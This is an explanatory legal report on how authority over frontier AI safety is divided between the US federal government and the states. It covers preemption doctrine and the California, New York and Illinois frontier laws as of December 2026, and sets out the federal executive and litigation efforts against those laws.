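# Dividing authority over frontier AI safety between the US federal government and the states, and whether the division can last

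## The law of preemption and where matters stand

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make laws about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). When the two conflict, federal law displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress, the White House, state legislatures and AI companies disagree about how far preemption should go for the most capable AI systems, which legislators call frontier models. Some want a single set of national rules that states cannot add to. Others want a federal minimum that states can exceed, or would prefer no federal law to a weak one.

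### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model above a size threshold set by statute. Legislators usually measure size by the computation used in training, and the usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives that figure for the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the July 2026 House bill at the centre of the current argument. Few developers can pay for training at that scale. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, as saying that it focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of AI development.

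Most software is made for a particular job, so governments can regulate it under the law covering that job, such as medical device law for medical software or lending law for credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no single job, and some of the dangers that worry legislators come from the model itself, whatever its customers do with it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Frontier statutes call such dangers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass death, injury or very large property damage, with thresholds that differ by statute. Some of these harms could occur before a company sells anything, so the July bill would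 let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model, as well as its release, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Two governments, the same companies

States can pass safety laws without permission from Congress. They hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general power to govern that includes making laws for public health, safety and welfare. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), points out that the federal government has no such general power. It must act under one of the powers listed in the Constitution. For regulating business, the important one is the commerce power, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries.

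The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. So although states have broad power over AI safety, Congress can override their laws wherever the Constitution gives it power to legislate.

People have long disagreed about whether Congress should do so, and the two sides have been fairly stable. According to Adkins and colleagues, supporters of broad preemption point to uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value experiment and the closer accountability of state governments. They also argue that state common law (judge-made law, including the law under which injured people sue) fills gaps that regulators leave. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that both sides appeared at a Washington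 panel on 1 December 2026. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, asked for one standard that companies can follow in all fifty states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy".

Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The division is not clean, because his own Utah proposal would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which is much of what the federal frontier bill would do.

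### Express, field and conflict preemption

Courts treat preemption as a question about what Congress intended, and they look for the answer first in the text of the statute.

Express preemption, the plainest kind, occurs when Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court held that this stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on airline fare advertisements. Small changes in wording greatly affect how much state law is displaced. Courts read "related to" broadly. Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act, by contrast, a federal rule displaces a state rule only by "covering" its subject, which the Court takes to mean that the federal rule must substantially subsume the subject.

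Field preemption needs no such clause. A court infers that Congress meant to occupy a whole subject, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law or because the federal interest is dominant. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime for foreign nationals to break a federal rule about carrying registration papers, even though the state law only reinforced the federal one.

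Because field preemption has such severe consequences, the Court has warned judges against inferring it from a long and detailed federal statute alone. It has also defined some fields narrowly. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court let California block new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because California's reasons were economic. States could hardly defend their frontier AI laws the same way, since the stated purpose of those laws is safety.

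Conflict preemption comes in two forms. One is impossibility, where nobody can obey both the federal and the state law. The Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, which leaves the grower nothing lawful to sell. The Court calls impossibility a demanding defence, but has accepted it where obeying both laws was less clearly impossible. Federal law forbids makers of generic drugs to change their labels on their own, so the Court threw out lawsuits under state law that faulted them for weak warnings, even though the makers could have asked the federal regulator for a new label or stopped selling the drug.

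The other form is obstacle preemption, which applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court held that federal law preempted a state-law claim against Honda for leaving out a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of passive restraint. Judges applying the doctrine have to work out purposes that Congress may never have put into words. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch want the Court to abandon it for that reason. Theirs was a minority position when Adkins and colleagues wrote in 2023.

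A narrow preemption clause in a frontier AI bill would not guarantee that state laws outside it survive. In *Geier*, the Court found that the vehicle-safety statute's express preemption clause did not reach the claim against Honda, but held the claim preempted anyway as an obstacle to the federal scheme. The July bill's clause names three subjects, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists as risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If a state required something else, such as a test before release, a developer could still argue that the requirement obstructs the federal scheme.

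### The presumption against preemption

Many statutes can be read in two ways, and the Supreme Court applies a presumption against preemption that favours the states in such cases. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), it said that federal law does not supersede the states' historic police powers unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". A judge who applies the presumption to an ambiguous clause picks the reading that displaces less state law.

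It is hard to tell how much weight the presumption against preemption still carries. The Court has called it a cornerstone of its case law but has also decided several preemption cases without mentioning it, including *Geier* and the generic-drug cases. The doubt is greatest for express preemption clauses. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains such a clause, and the lower courts have since split. Adkins and colleagues cite four federal appeals courts that dropped the presumption in express preemption cases and one, the Third Circuit, that kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is among the four.

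It is also unclear whether the presumption against preemption applies to subjects that the federal government regulated first. In 2000 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to maritime commerce, citing the long federal presence there. In 2009 the Court applied it to drug labels, which the federal government had regulated for more than a century.

A court could treat frontier AI safety as a traditional state subject, because states have long regulated public safety, or as a new one, because no government has long regulated frontier models. Drafters of a federal statute who care whether a particular state law survives should therefore say so in the text, since a court may not apply the presumption against preemption.

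### Floors, ceilings and the other terms

A floor is a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. The federal hazardous-waste statute, for example, lets states impose more stringent requirements than the federal ones. Someone has to decide which state laws count as stricter, and Congress has sometimes specified who. Its law on the settlement of home purchases assigns the decision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which may not find a state law inconsistent with the federal one if it determines that the state law protects consumers better.

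A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. Under the vehicle-safety statute, once a federal standard is in force for some aspect of a car's performance, any state standard on that aspect must be identical to it.

A moratorium bans state regulation for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule in its place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House discussion draft from June 2026 that would impose one for three years. The Senate rejected a ten-year version by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

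A savings clause lists state laws that the preemption clause does not reach, but it may not protect them from implied preemption, meaning field or conflict preemption. The vehicle-safety statute had a savings clause under which compliance with federal standards did not "exempt any person from any liability under common law". In *Geier* the Court read the express preemption clause narrowly because of those words, but it held that they did not make implied preemption harder to establish, and it ruled for Honda.

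A waiver is permission from a federal body for a state to apply a law that federal law would otherwise displace. The best-known example is in the Clean Air Act, which bars states from setting emission standards for new cars but lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency for permission to set its own. States can reduce friction with federal law themselves by including a federal-equivalence clause in a state law, which lets a company satisfy that law by complying with a comparable federal rule.

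### What Congress may not order a state to do

All of these tools act on companies, by freeing them from a state rule or holding them to a federal one. But Congress may not give orders to state governments. Lawyers call this limit the anticommandeering rule, and it rests on two Supreme Court cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a federal law that ordered a state to regulate according to federal standards. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down another that compelled state officers to enforce federal law by running background checks on handgun buyers.

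The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). Congress had made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting, though it had not made the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks in 2014, and the sports leagues sued. Seven justices held that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much an order as requiring it to pass one, rejecting the argument that the federal law was different because it only told states what not to do. The Court said the rule against such orders protects liberty, keeps clear which government voters should hold responsible, and stops Congress from shifting the costs of regulation to the states.

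*Murphy* then set two conditions for a valid preemption clause. Congress must be using a power the Constitution gives it, and the clause must be best read as regulating private actors. A frontier AI bill should easily meet the first. The July bill's official summary, reproduced in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". The commerce power even covers certain economic activity inside a single state, according to Midpage's online case summary, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, which cites *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005).

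A clause's wording alone doesn't settle whether it meets the second condition. The airline statute's clause reads like a command to the states ("no State ... shall enact or enforce any law"), but the Court accepts it because it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. The Court rejected the clause that barred states from authorizing sports betting because it neither gave private parties a right nor restricted them. A moratorium on state AI laws that imposed no federal duties would have to meet the condition through the right it gave developers. The airline precedent suggests that it could, if Congress drafted it as a right.

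Under this rule, Congress can free a frontier AI developer from California's reporting duties, but it cannot make California repeal them or order New York's attorney general to enforce a federal audit requirement. It can, however, let a state regulate an activity on condition that the state conforms to federal standards (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Any scheme of shared enforcement has to rest on that kind of consent. A federal law that breaks the rule could lose its other provisions too. In *Murphy* the Court struck down the whole betting statute because it found that no other provision could stand without the invalid ones.

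### The position in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, Congress has passed no frontier-safety statute, while California, New York and Illinois each have one. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch, beginning with an executive order in December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast notes that none of them is a statute. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the July bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws. She published an outline on 19 November but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte of California, has not signed on to the changes. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends unless it becomes law first. The new Congress sits in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259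 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump. Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

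## What California, New York and Illinois already require

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. The three laws are very similar because New York and Illinois took most of their text from California's.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, then negotiated amendments and signed those on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute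 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendments replaced much of the act with California's text but kept several of New York's original provisions. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties do not apply until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, only California's law is in force.

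### The duties side by side

Each of these laws requires companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. None sets a safety standard that a model must pass or requires a state to approve a model before release. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, the statutory name for the most serious failures.

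The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
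| Published safety framework | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review; must describe practices "in detail" | Yes, with yearly review |
| Report on each new model | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Summary of risks from the company's internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
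| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours of having grounds to believe that an incident occurred |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes; employees can sue | None in the act | Yes; no right to sue under the act |
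| Filing on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
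| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

### Frameworks and reports on new models

The three laws list, in almost the same words, ten topics that a safety framework must cover. These include how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. Each company decides what its framework says about these topics, so one that set a very high threshold for danger would still comply as long as it described the threshold and kept to it.

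A framework has legal force because the developer must comply with it. If a large developer promises to run a certain test before release and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The developer can also change the promise, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The July bill would be stricter here because, according to its summary, a federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

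Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, with details such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Under all three laws, developers can meet these requirements with a system card, the technical document they commonly publish with a new model, if it contains the required information.

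Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

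### Incident reports and risks inside the company

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, and that period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. A company still investigating a suspected incident might therefore have to report it to New York and Illinois before California's 15 days had begun.

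In Illinois, the incident report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue, as well as to the state's emergency agency. In New York, it goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding it to the attorney general but does not have to forward it.

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which can include models the public has never seen. All three legislatures meant to exempt these summaries from public-records requests, but New York's exemption refers to the wrong section of the RAISE Act, apparently because of a drafting error.

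### Illinois's audit

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins points out that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result.

The Illinois law does not require the auditor to test a model, although Digital Policy Alert classifies it as a testing requirement. The audit covers compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. That section obliges a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether it did. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departure from the rules. The audit does not cover whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a developer that faithfully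 follows weak rules could get a clean report.

The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of whatever it has published under the act, though it can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act guarantees the agency and the attorney general only the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted versions.

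### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling their managers or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the state's act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

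California and Illinois differ on what happens after retaliation. In California an employee can sue, and a court may award attorney's fees and order temporary relief. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois copied the prohibition without these remedies. Its act creates no private right to sue and does not include retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty. An Illinois employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves intact.

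The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on whatever protection other laws give them.

### Ownership filings and penalties

New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, but includes nothing about the safety of its models. Companies that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Large developers must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the law, which gives both states money for oversight that does not depend on fines. California has no equivalent.

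In all three states, the larger civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing those penalties.

None of the laws explains how to count a violation that lasts for weeks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares them with the June draft, notes that states might be able to penalise several violations on a single day. If each state counted one failure to report an incident as one violation, the combined maximum penalty in the three states would be $3 million for a first offence and $7 million for a repeat. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is less than 1% of that revenue.

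### California's new laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. They give official standing to people who check AI systems but do not require any developer to hire them.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, a broader skill than checking compliance with a company's own rules. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and develop procedures for suspending or removing them.

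The law expressly lets developers go without an audit, but it gives them a modest reason to buy one, since an audit might help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would be expected to impair their independence. The public will be able to report misconduct to the agency.

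State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented it in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The new laws change little for frontier developers right away. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and the new laws do not require them to use any. But if California's legislature later copied Illinois's audit requirement, the state would already have vetted auditors and an agency to supervise them. The July bill might not interfere with the new laws, since its summary describes a ban on new state obligations for AI developers, and these laws put their obligations on auditors and a state agency.

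### How the laws have worked so far

New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so they have no compliance record. Only California could have taken enforcement action so far, under a law that has been in force for eleven months and keeps much of the evidence confidential.

SB 53 requires companies to post their frameworks and model reports on their websites, but the existence of these documents is weak evidence that the law has changed anything. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though some of the reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Finding out whether SB 53 has fixed this would require comparing each company's earlier documents with its later ones, then checking whether the company did what it promised. Outsiders can attempt the comparison, but they cannot easily check what companies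 did because California does not require audits.

Incidents are even harder to judge. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public-records law. The office can share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but its first public summary is not due until 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, so readers may not learn which company had an incident. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due on the same date and has the same limits.

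Few reported incidents would not prove that the models were safe, because the statutory definition of an incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury. A developer could have its model weights stolen and have nothing to report if nobody was hurt.

Congress might have only one state's official summary of incidents to work from if it drafts a federal law in 2027, because New York's first summary is not due until 2028 and Illinois's not until 2029. With so little evidence, it would be hard to show that the state laws have either succeeded or failed.

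### How far the laws conflict

The three state laws currently conflict very little. None forbids something that another requires, and a company can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule.

One framework could serve all three states if the company wrote it in enough detail for New York. One system card could serve as the model report everywhere if its risk summaries were machine-readable for Illinois. The company could send each state the same quarterly summary of internal risks and the same incident report, as long as it sent the incident report within 72 hours. A single internal channel could handle whistleblower reports in both California and Illinois.

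Other duties need separate work. New York and Illinois each prescribe their own form for the ownership filing, set different renewal cycles, and charge companies to cover their own costs. The Illinois audit has no counterpart that a company could reuse. Incident reports may have identical text, but the company must send them to an agency in each state and to the Illinois attorney general, any of which could find a report late or incomplete.

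The complaint that developers face contradictory state rules is therefore not a good description of these three laws, though it is more plausible as a prediction. The texts match today because legislators copied them, and nothing obliges the states to keep them matched. New York's office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2027, and agencies in New York and Illinois will make their own recommendations later.

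The states have also tended to add duties as they copied one another's laws. New York shortened the reporting deadline, raised the penalty for repeat violations and introduced the ownership filing. Illinois kept all of these and added the audit. A fourth state could do the same. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The Daily Herald reported his remarks as part of a push for a national framework led by the states.

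The California and Illinois legislatures have accepted the case for a single set of rules within their own states. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois went further and reserved all regulation of frontier models to the state.

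## Choosing the instrument that displaces state law

The federal government has five ways to act against a state AI law. Congress can pass a statute that overrides it, an agency can issue a rule, the Justice Department can sue, an agency can withhold money from the state, and the White House can pressure state politicians. The first three can stop a state from enforcing its law even if the state objects, but the last two work only if the state gives in.

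| Instrument | Effect on a state law | What it depends on | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Displaces every state law that its text covers | Both chambers of Congress, and the president's signature or a veto override | A later Congress |
| Agency rule | Displaces state laws that conflict with it | Power that Congress has already given the agency | A court, or the same agency under new leadership |
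| Lawsuit | Stops enforcement if the court agrees | A federal statute, rule or constitutional provision that the state law breaks | An appeal, or a redrafted state law |
| Funding condition | None, unless the state repeals the law or agrees not to enforce it | Money the state wants, and legal authority to attach the condition | The end of the grant, or a state that does without it |
| Political pressure | None, unless legislators or the governor change course | State politicians who share the White House's view or fear its opposition | The next legislative session |

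Without a statute, the Trump administration has tried the other four, mostly through an executive order that the president signed on 11 December 2025.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) lists three objections to state AI laws: they add up to fifty different sets of rules, they push companies to build ideological bias into models, and some of them regulate beyond the state's borders. The order calls for a national standard, which Congress would have to enact. In the meantime, it directs federal officials to work against "onerous" state laws, but it does not define "onerous".

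An executive order directs federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one, and this order ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that California sued under SB 53 could not use the order as a defence. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, made this objection within days, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

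Butler is right about that, but the order does not rely on such a power. It assigns each agency a task under an existing law, so its force depends on how much those laws authorize.

### The Justice Department's lawsuits

Trump's order gave the attorney general, Pam Bondi, 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. She created it on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's three possible grounds for a suit: the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is unlawful for some other reason. The second ground is weak against frontier safety laws, because Congress has passed no frontier-safety statute for federal regulations to carry out.

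The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law was in Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex, rather than with frontier safety. It also required companies to disclose information about AI systems used for sensitive purposes. Trump's order had singled out the act on the theory that it might force models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes.

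Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. The law exempted AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argued, among other things, that this exemption authorised unequal treatment of protected groups without the justification the Constitution requires.

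No court ruled on that argument. After the department stepped in, xAI agreed not to request a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the act while the case proceeded, until Colorado's attorney general had finished writing detailed rules under it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that, in return, the state would not enforce the act against xAI until the court decided the request. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and focused on consequential automated decisions. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

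The new law came only twenty days after the department intervened, and the lawsuit probably helped people in Colorado who already wanted a weaker law. Polis had told legislators about his reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and in August 2025, before the executive order, the legislature had postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

It also set no precedent, so if another state enacted Colorado's original text, the department would have to start over. The argument about the diversity exemption does not apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because none of them regulates how models treat different groups of people.

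The department backed xAI again in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota had banned technology that generates realistic nude images from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on First Amendment grounds on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state. He did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

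Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. A developer that asked for emergency relief from SB 53 now would have to explain why it had waited eleven months. Delay is easier to justify in New York and Illinois because their laws are not yet in force, but they soon will be.

The task force no longer exists as a separate body. On 13 October 2026 Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, created a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI), and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it took over the old group's staff and open matters. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its duties, which centre on criminal and civil cases against those who misuse AI, including foreign governments and fraudsters. The list also includes the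 department's own civil suits, so the new group can still sue states, but that is now a small part of the work rather than its whole purpose.

### The interstate commerce argument

The task force's first ground is a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts infer from Congress's commerce power that states may not interfere too much with trade among the states, even where Congress has not legislated. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

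Critics of state frontier laws argue that these laws let California regulate a national industry, under rules that people in other states had no vote on. In their view, a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly protect its weights to one standard for Californians and another for Texans, so if California makes the developer keep a promise, the developer has to keep it everywhere.

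The Supreme Court dealt with a very similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so in practice the law set housing standards for farms in places like Iowa. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against other states, but argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule.

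The producers came closer with the *Pike* test, losing five to four, and the majority disagreed on why. Three of the five thought judges have no way to weigh a cost in dollars against a moral benefit. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Six of the nine justices would still let courts do the weighing, so the test survives.

Frontier laws should do well under this test. They impose the same duties on developers from every state, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, which makes it hard to call SB 53 protectionist. Writing and publishing documents costs far less than rebuilding barns, especially since the major developers were already publishing frameworks. The benefit to weigh against that cost is the prevention of mass deaths. A challenger could say that this benefit is speculative, but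 a judge would have to be quite confident to rule that the cost of paperwork clearly outweighs it.

The burden on interstate commerce would grow if states imposed contradictory duties, which the three existing laws do not. The frontier laws also reach further than the law in *Ross*, which concerned pork sold in California, because they also require summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. If a developer ran an unreleased model only on its own computers in another state, California's interest would be harder to connect to anything that happened in California. The Court in *Ross* left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state, and the internal-use requirement looks like the part of the frontier laws most vulnerable to one.

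Congress can settle the dormant Commerce Clause question at any time, because the doctrine applies only where Congress has not authorised the states to act. A federal floor that clearly preserved stricter state laws would therefore also protect them from challenges under the doctrine. The authorisation must be unmistakable, because courts do not infer it from Congress's silence.

### Disclosure laws and the First Amendment

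SB 53 and its two successors mainly require companies to document and disclose information. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and the executive order specifically told officials to look for state laws with unconstitutional disclosure requirements. The leading cases so far come from California and concern other disclosure laws.

The AI case is *xAI v. Bonta*, in which xAI challenged California's AB 2013 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that the law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to disclose a high-level summary of the datasets they used. On 4 March 2026 the district court refused to suspend it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's finding that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on the First Amendment but not a likelihood. The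 ruling still gives California some reason for concern because, as Lawfare points out, the judge reviewed the law more strictly than courts have traditionally reviewed regulatory disclosure rules.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued there that the law compels only facts that help consumers choose a product, which he called "classic commercial speech" in a passage quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts give governments more latitude with commercial speech. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

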